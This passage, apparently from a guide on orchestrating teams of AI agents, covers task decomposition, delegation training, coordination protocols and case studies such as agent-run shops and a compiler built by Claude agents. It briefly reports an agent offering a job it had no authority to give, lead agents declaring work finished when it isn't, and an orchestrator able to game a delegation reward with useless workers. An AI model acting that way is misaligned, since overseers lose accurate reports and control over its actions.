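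The priorities also determine what the agents do if time runs short. If they have properly read only 560 of the 600 contracts by the deadline, they should finish late, because completeness ranks above the deadline. A company that needed something by 17:00, even if incomplete, would have to rank the deadline above completeness. The agents would then deliver 560 entries with a list of the 40 that are missing.

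### A product written by OpenAI's Codex agents

The OpenAI product shows how much people must still specify when agents write all the code. Work began in late August 2025 with an empty repository, the store for a project's files. The team decided that people would write no code, and its members gave tasks to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Five months later the repository held about a million lines. Three engineers, later seven, had directed the agents through roughly 1,500 pull requests, which are proposed changes to the code. Hundreds of people inside OpenAI had used the product. Lopopolo estimates that the work took a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand, though nobody built a handwritten version to compare.

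The engineers set priorities, turned users' feedback into acceptance criteria and checked the outcomes. Agents did almost all the code review, and human review was optional. Early progress was slow because the engineers had not yet specified enough about the project and its tools. When an agent failed, the engineers asked what it lacked, such as a tool or a document, and had Codex supply it. By February 2026, an agent given one prompt could reproduce a fault, fix it, test the fix and merge the change, involving a person only when a decision needed judgement.

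Maintaining quality took more human effort than a reader would expect from the headline figures. Codex copied patterns already in the repository, including bad ones, and for a time the team spent every Friday, a fifth of its working week, cleaning up. The engineers then wrote their preferences down as rules, such as using shared code instead of writing new versions of it. Background agents now look for violations and propose fixes, most of which a person can review in under a minute. It is still unknown whether such a codebase stays coherent over several years.

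### Shops run by agents

The agent-run shops began with much shorter instructions. Andon Labs gave Luna $100,000 and told it to open a shop and make a profit. Mona was told to run a profitable café, be friendly and work out the details itself.

| Business | Start | Latest results |
|---|---|---|
| Shop in Anthropic's office, second phase | 2025 | Few weeks with a loss by December 2025 |
| Andon Market, San Francisco | April 2026 | No profit; $60,000 of the $100,000 left in September |
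| Café in Stockholm | April 2026 | No profit; fewer than 10 purchases on most days in November |
| 15 online businesses | 30 November 2026 | All lost money within 77 hours |

The office shop improved after Anthropic gave it newer models, better tools and fixed procedures. Claudius now had to research the price and delivery time of a new product before quoting them, and it could always see what it had paid for its stock. Anthropic considers the procedures among the most effective changes, but it made several changes at once, so the effect of each is uncertain.

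The other businesses have done worse. The café took in $5,700 in its first weeks and spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget, partly on setup. On many days in November, Mona's tokens cost as much as the café took in, or more, according to Tuutti (2026) in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes an SFGate report that the San Francisco store's revenue is also far below the cost of its tokens.

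In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI agents had three days to build 15 online businesses, each with $1,000. The businesses made 12 sales between them, worth $825.91, and lost $2,742 in total, before the cost of running the models. Individual losses ranged from $18 to $503, and the business that lost the most had made two sales. GPT-6.2 Astra sold nothing but came first, with an average loss of $89, because it spent little. The test was too short to show much about what the agents could do in a year.

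Results look far better in simulation. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, the earlier GPT-6 Astra finished a simulated year of running a vending machine with an average of $15,515. The simulation covers one simple business, with no baristas, landlords or labour inspectors. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told Fortune that the agents do better when the operation is simpler.

People at the lab took part in at least one decision at Luna's shop, although Petersson also said that these businesses run without a human decision-maker. In August 2026 the shop dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. The lab prompted Luna to look up its attendance policy and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna recommended dismissal, and people at the lab reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. A clerk at the shop told IEEE Spectrum that it was "almost like I'm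 running the store", with an AI that has a checklist.

### What people kept by choice and what the agents got wrong

People did some of this work because they wanted to keep control of it. Anthropic gave Claudius no access to a payment interface, so a person had to check each purchase. Andon Labs formally employs the shop's staff on guaranteed pay, so nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgement alone. In Anthropic's own teams, people always set the main goal. The agents weren't allowed to try these tasks, so these cases aren't evidence that they would do them badly.

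People had to do other work because the agents failed at it. Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove, then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven until the staff explained that the eggs would probably explode. It also bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches, according to the Andon Labs account quoted by Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*. Claudius offered an employee a job as a security officer at $10 an hour, which was below California's minimum wage, and it had no authority to hire anyone. These are failures of practical judgement, and a longer specification would not have prevented all of them, because few people would think to write down that eggs need a stove.

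Judgements of taste fall between the two. OpenAI's engineers turned part of their taste into rules that software can check, such as naming conventions and limits on file size, and they accept correct, maintainable code even if they don't like its style. But people had to notice what they disliked before they could write a rule against it. Choosing what to sell is harder to reduce to rules. The SFGate reporter found Luna's stock a jumble of novelty gifts. That is one visitor's opinion, but the shop's sales give it some support.

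A company can find out which decisions people should keep by having them review every decision at first. One team at Anthropic did this when it used agents to work through a large backlog of software tasks. People marked the decisions that needed human input, taught the agents to bring similar decisions to them, and gradually handed over more complex changes. In the invented contracts job, the head of procurement might begin by reading every draft letter and later read only those that depart from the standard terms.

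### Who is legally answerable

An AI agent is not a legal person, so nobody can sue it. The organisation that uses the agent is generally liable for what it does, though it may have a claim against the software supplier. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer whom its chatbot had misinformed about a bereavement fare. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In most US states, under versions of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, software agents can also form a binding contract even if no person has seen the terms. An agent that sends a renewal letter by mistake could therefore commit the organisation to an expensive contract.

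Neither the EU nor the United States requires a person to oversee every AI agent. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk. Providers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. Organisations that use them must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. High-risk uses include recruitment and decisions to dismiss workers, but not the routine review of supplier contracts. Mona's work at the Stockholm café included screening CVs and interviewing applicants by phone, so the recruitment rules matter for agent-run businesses.

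The Act originally set these duties to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A company should check the text in force before relying on these dates. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, has applied since 2018 and still applies whatever happens to the AI Act. With some exceptions, it gives people the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them.

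## Splitting the work and writing the assignments

Once the specification is settled, the orchestrator has to turn it into assignments. Splitting the work poorly can cancel the benefit of using several agents, and a vague assignment can waste a worker's whole run.

### From outcomes to a plan

An orchestrator can plan the work in five steps.

1. List the outcomes that the specification asks for, and the tasks that produce them.
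2. Draw the dependencies. For each task, note which results it needs and what it changes.
3. Find the longest chain of dependent tasks, because no number of workers can finish the job sooner than this chain allows.
4. Keep the blocking step, meaning the task that everything else is waiting for.
5. Hand out at the same time only tasks that don't change the same things.

A language model can do much of the splitting itself. In *Org-Agent* (2026), which describes an assistant for whole organisations, a model lists the subtasks, works out which must come first, and corrects any cycles, where two tasks depend on each other and neither can start. Plans also change once work has begun. The planner in *Multi-Agent Computer Use* (2026) may rewrite tasks still waiting to start, but not those running or finished, and it can replan only a limited number of times.

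In the invented contracts job, suppose the orchestrator needs two hours to match suppliers to their owners, the 20 workers then need three hours each, in parallel, to read and draft, and assembling the register takes two more. The chain is seven hours long, and an hour of coordination brings the total to eight, as the elapsed-time formula gave earlier. Matching suppliers to owners is the blocking step. If the orchestrator gave it to a worker, nothing else could start sooner, and the orchestrator would have to write a briefing and wait for the answer.

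Real tasks often contain less parallel work than they seem to. Park, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses*, had a model label which earlier steps each step of an agent's run depended on. On average, 1.3 steps could happen at the same time in short runs and 2.7 in the longest runs. If all steps took equally long, running them in parallel would make the longest runs at most 2.7 times as fast. In *Beyond Sequential Interaction* (2026), which tested agents that operate software through its graphical interface, working in parallel shortened the chain of steps by a factor of about 2.2 on tasks that were easy to separate, but only 1.1 on serial ones.

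Two tasks can conflict even if they change different files. *Parallel AI Agent Collaboration as Graph-Structured Distributed Block Optimization* (Li, Demidovich and Richtárik, 2026) gives the example of a shop's software that fails to apply a discount. One agent adds the discount to the pricing code and another adds it to the checkout code. Each fix works alone, but together they apply the discount twice. A third agent repairs an unrelated fault in the receipt. If a correct discount is worth two points and a correct receipt one, combining all three changes gains only one point, while combining one discount fix with the receipt repair gains three.

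Li and colleagues prove that a coordinator can always keep a minimum share of the workers' separate gains if it knows which parts interact. When the parts fall into two groups with no interactions inside either group, it can keep at least half. When 20 parts all interact with each other, it can be sure of only a twentieth, which is no better than using one worker's change and discarding the other 19. The proof relies on a complete list of interactions. An unnecessary entry may weaken the guarantee, but a missing one can let conflicting changes through, so a coordinator that is unsure whether two parts interact should assume they do.

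### Where to cut

An orchestrator can divide a job by item, by function or by stage.

| Cut | In the invented contracts job | When it fits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| By item | Each worker reads and drafts for some of the contracts | Many similar items with few links between them | Links between items in different batches are easy to miss |
| By function | One worker looks for liability risks, another for data protection risks | The functions need different knowledge or tools, but not each other's results | Every worker has to read all the material |
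| By stage | One worker reads, another drafts, a third checks | A stage needs different permissions or a fresh reader | Later stages wait for earlier ones, and each handover loses information |

For large numbers of similar documents, dividing the work by item is usually best. In *APWA*, Rose, Laws and colleagues (2026) compared their own system, which does this, with an older system, MegaAgent. Asked to summarise a literary work, MegaAgent in one run created one agent for scenes, another for acts and a third for the whole text. The orchestrator ended the job before the slow scene agent had finished. On a test of extracting data from documents, MegaAgent produced output in only 6 of 20 attempts, and none of the extracted data was correct. Rose and colleagues attribute the failures to dividing work by role. But in the summarising test MegaAgent also ran on an older model than APWA did, so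 the division of work may not be the only cause.

Equal shares of items work badly when some items are closely linked. Yang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *When Parallelism Pays Off*, score each way of dividing a software project by

T = W + αC

where W is the time along the longest chain of work, C is the total strength of the dependencies that cross from one agent to another, and α sets how much those dependencies count. Giving every file to a different agent makes W small and C large, and giving all the files to one agent does the reverse. Their system, Co-Coder, therefore gives closely linked files to the same agent. A file that many others rely on gets its own agent, so that it doesn't wait behind other work, and one agent handles the files that tie the project together.

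On 10 small projects, Co-Coder passed 68.1% of the tests, compared with 56.8% for agents working in sequence. It was also 1.8 times as fast and 28% cheaper. On 18 larger projects, it was 2.1 times as fast and 35% cheaper. A system that divided those larger projects file by file was 1.56 times as fast as working in sequence but cost 60% more. The gains were largest where the files were most closely linked.

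### Cutting the contracts

In the invented example, the simplest way to split the work is to sort the 600 contracts alphabetically and give each worker 30. That would almost certainly separate the three suppliers with the same parent company, so no worker would see that the suppliers' renewals together exceed the cap. If their names fall at random in the alphabet, the chance that all three land in the same batch is about 1 in 440.

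Splitting the contracts by supplier group is better. The orchestrator matches suppliers to owners, then puts all of a group's contracts in the same batch. The worker with the three suppliers can add up the renewals, see that their total exceeds the cap, and hold all three letters as the specification requires. The workers no longer need a shared running total.

But supplier groups differ in size, so the batches will too. If the largest group has 45 contracts, its worker needs 4.5 hours at six minutes a contract, and the whole job takes 9.5 hours instead of 8. Because reading a contract doesn't change anything, the orchestrator can split the reading between workers and still have one worker write all of the group's letters. If reading takes four of the six minutes, a second worker could read 23 of the contracts while the first reads the other 22 and then drafts all 45 letters, which would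 take the first worker about three hours. The second worker should quote the relevant clauses in its notes so that the first can check them against the contracts.

### What an assignment must contain

A worker starts with an empty context window, so its assignment has to contain or point to everything it needs.

- The objective is the result the worker must produce.
- The context includes why the task matters, what others have already found and what remains uncertain.
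- The output format lets the orchestrator combine the results.
- The tools should be only those that the task requires.
- The boundaries mark off what other workers are doing and what nobody may do.
- The stopping rule defines when the work is finished, and when to give up.

Anthropic's research system gave workers short instructions, such as "research the semiconductor shortage", that didn't set boundaries between their tasks. As a result, one worker investigated the 2021 shortage of chips for cars, while two others duplicated each other's research on 2025 supply chains.

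Shared tools can also cause conflicts. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a system whose early versions gave workers the same tools as the main agent. Workers and the main agent sometimes tried to update the to-do list at the same time, so the developers removed the workers' access to it. A stopping rule is often a budget. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026) includes a budget in every assignment, along with a subgoal, selected context and a set of tools.

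Better instructions for delegating can improve results without any change to the model. *SearchSwarm* (Lan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek V3.2 on 200 questions from BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. The model scored 47.7% in an ordinary research harness, 50.0% when it could also create workers, and 57.7% when it also had detailed instructions on how to delegate. These instructions told it to brief each worker like a new colleague joining the investigation, but they also encouraged it to delegate more and made workers cite their sources, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the briefings.

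A bad assignment in the invented contracts job might read:

> Review the contracts in folder 7, flag any problems and draft the renewals.

The worker would have to guess what counts as a problem. It wouldn't know about the cap or who owns the suppliers, and it might send the letters. A good assignment is longer:

> Write a risk entry and a draft renewal letter for each of the 31 contracts in folder 7. They belong to eight supplier groups, listed in the attached owner table. The company must commit less than €5 million to any one group, and nobody has checked these groups' totals yet. In each entry, give the supplier, notice period, renewal value and every risk, with the number and exact words of the clause behind it. You may read the folder, the owner table and the specification, and write only to the folder "results 7". Other workers are handling all other suppliers. Do not send letters,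 contact suppliers, or change prices or contract lengths. If a group's total reaches €5 million, hold all its letters and report the total. Stop when every contract has an entry and either a letter or a reason for holding it. If you haven't finished after four hours, stop and list what remains.

### Keeping depth and number in check

Agents are poor judges of how much help a task needs. Early versions of Anthropic's research system sometimes created 50 workers for a simple question. The company added rough guidelines to the orchestrator's instructions: one agent making 3 to 10 tool calls for a simple fact, two to four workers for a comparison, and more than ten only for complex research.

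A worker may also pass its whole task to another worker, which passes it on again, so that no worker does it. *LCM* (Ehrlich and Blackman, 2026) describes a coding agent whose harness prevents this. A worker that wants to create another worker must state which part of its task it is handing over and which part it will keep. If it would keep nothing, the harness refuses the request and tells the worker to do the task itself.

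Ehrlich and Blackman argue that every level must then have less to do than the one above, so the chain has to end even without a fixed limit on depth. They saw no runaway delegation in their tests. But a worker could satisfy the rule by keeping something trivial, such as formatting the answer. The rule also doesn't apply to the top-level agent, or to an agent that divides its work among several workers at once, so it does little to limit the number of workers. Lan and colleagues limit delegation to one level by giving workers no tool for creating other workers, which is cruder but harder to get around.

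Some jobs need thousands of workers, and an orchestrator can't write thousands of assignments one by one without filling its context window. In APWA, the orchestrator writes one template and a table of data, and the software fills in the template's blanks from the table. In the invented contracts job, one template and a table of supplier groups would produce an assignment for every group. The orchestrator can also list the required outputs, and the software checks that they exist before it accepts the job as finished.

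APWA ran more than 2,500 agents at once. It took 157 seconds to summarise *Romeo and Juliet* at several levels of detail, and 329 seconds to do the same for Gibbon's *The History of the Decline and Fall of the Roman Empire*, which has 63 times as much text. A single request to the model failed on the longer work every time. APWA's quality still fell as tasks grew. On a test of removing personal data from records, it scored about 0.77 out of 1 with 512 records and 0.54 with 4,096. Templates also repeat any mistake in every assignment, so it makes sense to test a template on a few items first.

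### Training models to delegate

Some models don't delegate even when instructed to. When Lan and colleagues gave their harness to Tongyi DeepResearch, a small model trained for web research, it never created a worker. Developers have therefore begun to train models to delegate.

The Chinese company Moonshot did this with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earns a reward. Kimi Team (2026), in *Kimi K2.5*, describe a system called Agent Swarm in which only the orchestrator learns, while the workers stay fixed. If both changed at once, it would be hard to know which deserved the credit for a success, since a right answer doesn't mean that every worker did well. The reward is

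λ₁ × (creating workers) + λ₂ × (share of assigned tasks finished) + (quality of the final result)

Orchestrators are rewarded for creating workers because they otherwise tend to end up doing everything themselves. But an orchestrator could collect that reward by creating workers with nothing useful to do, so it is also rewarded when assigned tasks are finished. λ₁ and λ₂ shrink to zero during training, so by the end the reward depends only on the quality of the result.

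Moonshot also limits the number of critical steps, which in each round are the orchestrator's steps plus those of the worker that takes the most. If three workers take 10, 12 and 30 steps and the orchestrator takes one, the round counts as 31. A fourth worker could lower this number only by taking over part of the 30-step task.

SearchSwarm teaches delegation with examples instead of rewards. Lan and colleagues ran models in their harness, recorded how the models delegated, and trained Tongyi DeepResearch to imitate the recordings. They kept only runs that reached the right answer without faults such as invented citations. In some runs, they paired a strong orchestrator with weaker workers, because unreliable workers forced it to divide the task more carefully and check more of the results.

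| System | Test | Comparison | With trained delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Swarm | BrowseComp | 60.6% | 78.4% |
| Agent Swarm | WideSearch (collecting many facts) | 72.7% | 79.0% |
| Agent Swarm | Moonshot's own test | 41.6% | 58.3% |
| SearchSwarm | BrowseComp | 43.4% | 68.1% |
| SearchSwarm | Average of four open-ended research tests | 50.0 | 64.2 |

Agent Swarm's baseline is the same model working alone, and SearchSwarm's is the model before training. Agent Swarm also reached a given score on WideSearch 3 to 4.5 times as fast as one agent. Moonshot has since enlarged the system, and Kimi's *Agent Swarm Capabilities* gives a maximum of 300 workers and 4,000 steps.

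Delegation accounts for only part of these gains. Kimi K2.5 working alone scored 74.9% on BrowseComp when it could clear its context window as it filled up, which cuts Agent Swarm's advantage over a single agent from 17.8 points to 3.5. Even with delegation switched off, SearchSwarm's model scored 52.0% on 200 BrowseComp questions, while the original model scored 43.5%. Learning to delegate seems to have taught SearchSwarm's model to break down problems better in general.

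*Decoupled Multi-Agent Orchestration* (2026) points out that training on final results also makes failures hard to trace, because one reward for the whole job can't show whether the work was split badly or a subtask was handled badly. Orchestrators trained this way also have trouble using unfamiliar workers well. *E³-Orch* (2026) partly addresses the first problem by also rewarding plans that are complete and executable, and by taking cost into account.

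### How well current models delegate

Creating more workers doesn't necessarily save more time. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as orchestrators and found that Kimi K2.5 ran the most workers at once. Gemini 3 Flash ran fewer but saved the most time, because its workers waited less and repeated less of each other's work.

*MS-Eval*, an October 2026 benchmark, tests how well models decide whether to delegate. Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 166 office tasks, such as managing courses and preparing research presentations. From the task descriptions, they judged that 89 needed workers and 77 were better done alone, and they planned which workers an agent should use. Eight models then did the tasks with a choice of specialised workers, and again as single agents.

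The table's success and cost columns compare the two ways of working, using only tasks where the model delegated. A value of 1 means no difference. Both columns are derived from the study's published scores, and the costs cover only successful runs.

| Model | Failed to delegate when it should | Delegated when it shouldn't | Success relative to one agent | Cost relative to one agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
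| Kimi-K3 | 50.5% | 16.8% | 1.29 | 0.96 |
| Qwen-3.8-Max | 15.7% | 59.7% | 1.19 | 1.6 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 26.9% | 50.6% | 1.05 | 2.1 |
| GLM-5.3 | 8.9% | 64.9% | 1.03 | 1.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 16.8% | 57.1% | 1.02 | 2.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.3% | 29.8% | 0.85 | 1.9 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 79.7% | 9.0% | 0.75 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 93.5% | 0.74 | 2.6 |

GPT-5.6 Sol delegated almost everything and did worse as a result. Kimi-K3 was the only model that delegation made more successful, faster and cheaper, although it delegated on only about a third of the tasks. The harness was a modified version of a coding agent from Moonshot, which also makes Kimi-K3, so it may have suited that model.

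The labels for when to delegate are less reliable than the comparison with single agents. Ding and colleagues also gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash their ideal plan for each task. It followed the plans closely and took about 13% fewer critical steps than a single agent, but it succeeded about as often and cost 3.2 times as much. An agent can therefore divide the 89 tasks, but it doesn't necessarily need help with them.

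The study also compared individual runs and found 625 in which the delegation setup did better than a single agent and 703 in which it did worse. In 305 of the better runs, the main agent had worked alone, so delegation can't explain the improvement. Most of the other improvements came from keeping bulky material out of the main agent's context window and from doing work in parallel. In more than half of the cases where the delegation setup failed a task that a single agent had solved, a worker's failure had carried through to the result.

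### Delegating only what can be verified

Tomašev and colleagues propose a rule called contract-first decomposition that would prevent some of these failures. An agent may delegate a task only if it can check the result precisely. If the result is too subjective or complex to check, or checking it would take too many resources, the agent keeps splitting the task until each piece matches an available check, such as an automatic test or a formal proof. The researchers suggest skipping this procedure for short, predictable tasks with little at stake, because the negotiating and checking could take more resources than the task is worth.

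The rule suits programming, where tests are often available. After Co-Coder's agents have written a project, a lead agent runs the tests and sends each failure to the agent responsible for the affected file.

Splitting a task into pieces that are easy to check works less well when the quality of the result is hard to verify. An agent designing a logo can check its size, colours and legibility on a phone, but a logo can pass all these checks and still be dull. An agent reviewing research can compare every quotation with its source and still miss an important study. In both cases, the checks don't cover the quality people care about most, and having more pieces requires more coordination.

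SearchSwarm suggests that a partial check can be enough. Its workers do research that nobody can verify completely, but they must link each important conclusion to a source. The orchestrator often opens those links, apparently to check the claims, but leaves most of the searching to the workers. The trained system did much better than the original model on open-ended research, although that comparison doesn't separate the effect of delegation from that of the rest of the training.

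Elsewhere in the paper, Tomašev and colleagues make exceptions to the strict rule for trusted or closely supervised agents. These exceptions make the rule more practical, but they remove the guarantee that made it attractive.

In the invented contracts job, software can check that a quoted clause appears in the contract and that a group's total is correct, but it can't check that a worker has found every serious risk, because that would require another full reading. If the company applied the rule strictly, it couldn't delegate the search for risks, which is a large part of the job, so the specification relies on the lawyer's sample of 100 contracts instead. If even a few missed risks would be unacceptable, people would have to read more of the contracts.

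## Sharing out the work and coordinating while it runs

However well an orchestrator writes the assignments, agents will learn things during the work that other agents need to know. In the hypothetical contracts job, a worker might find a clause showing that one of its suppliers has a new owner, which moves the supplier into another worker's group. How the agents communicate determines whether the other worker finds out in time, who takes the next task, and what happens when two agents change the same thing.

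### An orchestrator with workers

In the simplest arrangement, the workers deal only with a central orchestrator. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) built a software team this way in *Aligning AI Teams*. A manager agent read the existing code, split the job into eight modules and handed one to each of eight coding agents. The manager could read files but had no tools for editing them. The coding agents shared a folder but couldn't message each other.

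This arrangement suits current models. According to Anthropic, agents work together efficiently when one can treat another as a tool, with a clear request and a clear answer. They do worse when they must treat each other as long-lived colleagues with their own goals. An orchestrator can also keep track of the whole job. But everything has to pass through it, so its context window fills up with other agents' results. If it leaves a finding out of its next message, a worker that needs it never gets it.

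### One event loop

In the harness that Srinivasan and colleagues wrote, each agent has a queue of events, which are new tasks or messages from other agents. In the invented contracts job, such a harness could work like this:

1. Worker 7 has finished its letters and its queue is empty. The harness stops calling its model, and the worker waits.
2. Worker 12 finds the clause about the new owner and sends it to the orchestrator. The harness puts the message in the orchestrator's queue.
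3. The message wakes the orchestrator. The harness adds it to the orchestrator's context window and calls the model, which asks to correct the owner table and to send the contract to worker 7. The harness does both, and the orchestrator goes back to waiting.
4. The new message wakes worker 7. It adds the renewal to the group's total, finds that the total has passed €5 million, holds the group's letters and reports to the orchestrator, which wakes again.
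5. When every queue is empty, the harness ends the run. It also ends the run if time runs out.

No agent has to keep checking for updates, and the orchestrator can react to one worker while the others keep working. But empty queues mean only that no agent has anything left to react to. If worker 12 had written the new owner's name in its own notes without sending a message, worker 7 would not have woken, and the run would have ended with the group over its cap.

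### A shared task list with messages

Agents can also choose their own tasks from a list. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes an experimental feature of the company's coding agent that works this way. A lead agent writes the list and records which tasks depend on others. When an agent finishes a task, it claims the next one that is unclaimed and not waiting on other tasks. Completing a task automatically releases those that depended on it. Each agent has a mailbox, and any agent can write to any other by name. When an agent stops, the harness sends its final answer to the lead, so the agent doesn't have to report it.

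A list works well when tasks differ in length, because a worker who finishes a short task can claim another. In the invented contracts job, each supplier group could be a task. The largest group has 45 contracts and takes one worker 4.5 hours, while the other 555 contracts take 20 workers about 2.8 hours. The reading and drafting would take more than 7 hours if a worker claimed the largest group last, but about 4.5 hours if a worker claimed it first and the other groups were small. The largest groups should therefore go at the top of the list.

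Direct messages are useful when agents need to argue. Anthropic suggests having five agents investigate different explanations for a software bug and try to disprove each other's, because a single agent tends to stop at the first plausible explanation.

The list relies on the agents' entries, though, and agents sometimes forget to mark a task as completed, which blocks every task that depends on it. The lead sometimes starts doing the tasks itself, or decides that the team has finished when it hasn't. *Claude Code Swarms* (Osmani, 2026) described a setting that restricted the lead to coordination, which addresses the first of the lead's faults but not the second. Anthropic advises starting with three to five agents and giving each five or six tasks. For edits to a single file, it recommends one session or ordinary workers instead.

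### A shared forum and code repository

Agents can divide up work without a lead agent or a task list. In Anthropic's vulnerability search, they coordinated through a shared forum, where they worked out who would do what. For building software, Anthropic added a shared repository, so each agent could work on its own machine and then open a pull request to add its changes.

The forum worked well in the vulnerability search, where an agent that missed a flaw didn't spoil the other agents' work. Coordination is much harder when one agent's code has to fit another's.

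Forums also take a lot of reading. If each of 45 agents posts one message and reads everyone else's, that makes 1,980 reads in total, and each one takes up space in an agent's context window.

### Bidding, and protocols for dealing with other agents

In the contract net protocol, agents bid for a task and a manager awards it. Bidding is worthwhile when agents differ in tools, prices or access to data, but copies of one agent would make much the same bids. In the invented contracts job, if the orchestrator announced all 600 contracts separately and all 20 workers bid for each, it would have to compare 12,000 bids for work that any worker could do. The large coding runs that Anthropic and Cursor, a maker of AI coding tools, described in 2026 did not use bidding.

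Two open protocols standardise some of the communication. The Model Context Protocol (2026), or MCP, connects AI applications to tools, data and services (Jones, 2026). It standardises how an application finds out which tools a server offers, calls one and proves that it has permission. Agent2Agent, or A2A, standardises how one agent delegates work to another. It defines a card describing an agent's skills and how to reach it, a task with a state such as "working" or "completed", the messages between the agents, and the results (Ghumare, 2026). The delegating agent cannot see the other's tools, memory, model or plan. Neither protocol determines how to split a goal, which agent should get a task, how to prevent two agents from changing the same file, or whether the result is any good.

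The card is the closest thing A2A has to bidding. A routing agent can read the skills on several cards and choose where to send a task, and the chosen agent can reject it. Unlike a bid, though, a card describes the agent in general and isn't a response to a particular task. Ghumare also compares the examples on a card to product copy, so the router may be relying on promotional descriptions.

### How agents avoid collisions

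Agents waste work when two of them do the same task, and can destroy work when they change the same thing. Claiming tasks helps prevent duplication. When two of Carlini's compiler agents created a claim file for the same task, Git, the program that tracked changes to the code, forced the second agent to pick another task. But an agent that crashes can leave its claim behind, which keeps other agents from doing the task. Claims also don't help when two tasks have different names but involve the same work.

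A lock prevents other agents from changing a file until the holder releases it. Cursor tried this with a file in which agents recorded who was doing what. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that agents held the lock for too long, forgot to release it, failed while holding it, or changed the file without holding it. Even when locking worked, 20 agents slowed to the output of two or three because most of them were waiting.

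Cursor then let agents read the file freely, but rejected an agent's edit if the file had changed since that agent last read it. With this approach, called optimistic concurrency control, agents don't wait for a lock, but an agent whose edit is rejected has to reread the file and retry. It was simpler and more robust than locking, though agents still had trouble coordinating.

Giving each agent its own files avoids most editing conflicts. Anthropic recommends this for teams of Claude Code agents, because two agents editing the same file overwrite each other's work. But an agent that needs a change in another agent's file has to ask for the change, work around the problem or leave it unfixed.

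Coding agents often work on separate copies of the code and merge their changes afterwards. Git can usually combine changes to different parts of a file automatically. When two agents have changed the same lines, it reports a conflict, and someone has to understand both changes to resolve it. Lin reports in *Agent swarms and the new model economics* that Cursor's workers were bad at this and usually overwrote the other agent's change or abandoned their own.

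Changes can also merge without a conflict and still be wrong together. In the earlier shop example, the two discount fixes were in different files, so Git would have merged both, and only a test of the merged program would have revealed the double discount.

The invented contracts job can avoid most collisions if each worker writes only to its own results folder, only the orchestrator changes the owner table, and nobody edits the contracts.

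### Groups of up to 80 agents building a game

In August 2026, Anthropic reported how groups of agents coped with a project whose parts depend on each other. Groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build an open-world fantasy game that people could play as text in a web browser. All the groups had a forum and a shared repository. Anthropic used five of its models and three prompts:

- The first prompt told the agents to form teams and work with each other.
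- The second also said which types of team to form, such as core programming, artistic direction and play-testing.
- The third made one agent the chief executive and told the others to take assignments from it.

Anthropic measured what share of pull requests each group had merged by the end, and how much code the agents shared. An agent's code-sharing score for a file is the fraction that others wrote, so an agent that wrote 90% of a file scores 0.1. Its overall score is an average across files, with more weight given to those it mostly wrote itself.

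Groups running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, the oldest models, merged less than half of their proposed changes, and that share fell steeply as the groups grew. With 80 agents, they opened 876 and 980 pull requests respectively but closed few. The agents worked in the same files, often made conflicting changes, and then abandoned those changes. Groups running Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview merged far more, but mainly because their agents hardly worked together. The median agent in these groups wrote most of the code in each of its files. Only the Claude Sonnet 5 groups merged most of their changes while sharing a relatively large amount of code.

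Agents can reach a high merge rate by keeping to separate files instead of coordinating. Keeping to separate files isn't necessarily a fault, since Anthropic recommends it to its own users. Neither measure is much of a guide to the quality of the games, which were all bad, including those from Sonnet 5. They didn't run at human speed, had baffling interfaces and were very hard to learn.

The prescribed roles and the chief executive made little difference. Anthropic says the models have poor taste in games and need a lot of human direction. If so, a chief executive running on the same model could share out the work but would have the same poor taste.

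### Sixteen agents building a C compiler

The agents that built Carlini's compiler usually worked on whichever problem seemed most obvious next. This worked well while there were many separate problems, because each agent could take a different failing test. Once the compiler passed 99% of the tests, each agent tried to get a different small open-source program to compile. Merge conflicts were frequent, but the agents could resolve them.

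The arrangement failed when the agents reached the Linux kernel, which is a single large job. All 16 hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes, so the group was no better than one agent. Carlini changed the test and left the agents as they were. The new test compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC, the standard compiler, and the rest with the agents' compiler. If the kernel worked, the agents' compiler had handled its share correctly. If it didn't, the test could recompile some of that share with GCC and try again to narrow down where the fault was.

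Agents could now fix different bugs in different files at the same time. But some pairs of files failed only when the agents' compiler compiled both, and finding those pairs required another technique.

Claude can't tell how much time has passed and would spend hours running tests, so the harness offered a fast option that ran only 1% or 10% of them. Each agent always got the same sample, so it could notice when it had broken something. The samples differed between agents so that the group still covered everything. Carlini also gave some agents permanent jobs, such as removing duplicated code, criticising the design and maintaining the documentation.

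The agents read 2 billion tokens and wrote 140 million over nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of just under $20,000. The compiler passes 99% of the tests in most standard test suites and can build large programs such as the database PostgreSQL. It still can't build every project, and its tools for turning compiled code into finished programs were somewhat buggy. Chris Lattner, who created the compiler framework LLVM, called it "a competent textbook implementation" in a review that Willison quotes in *The Claude C Compiler*. Carlini tried hard to fix the remaining problems but only partly succeeded, and concluded that the compiler had nearly reached the limits of Claude Opus 4.6.

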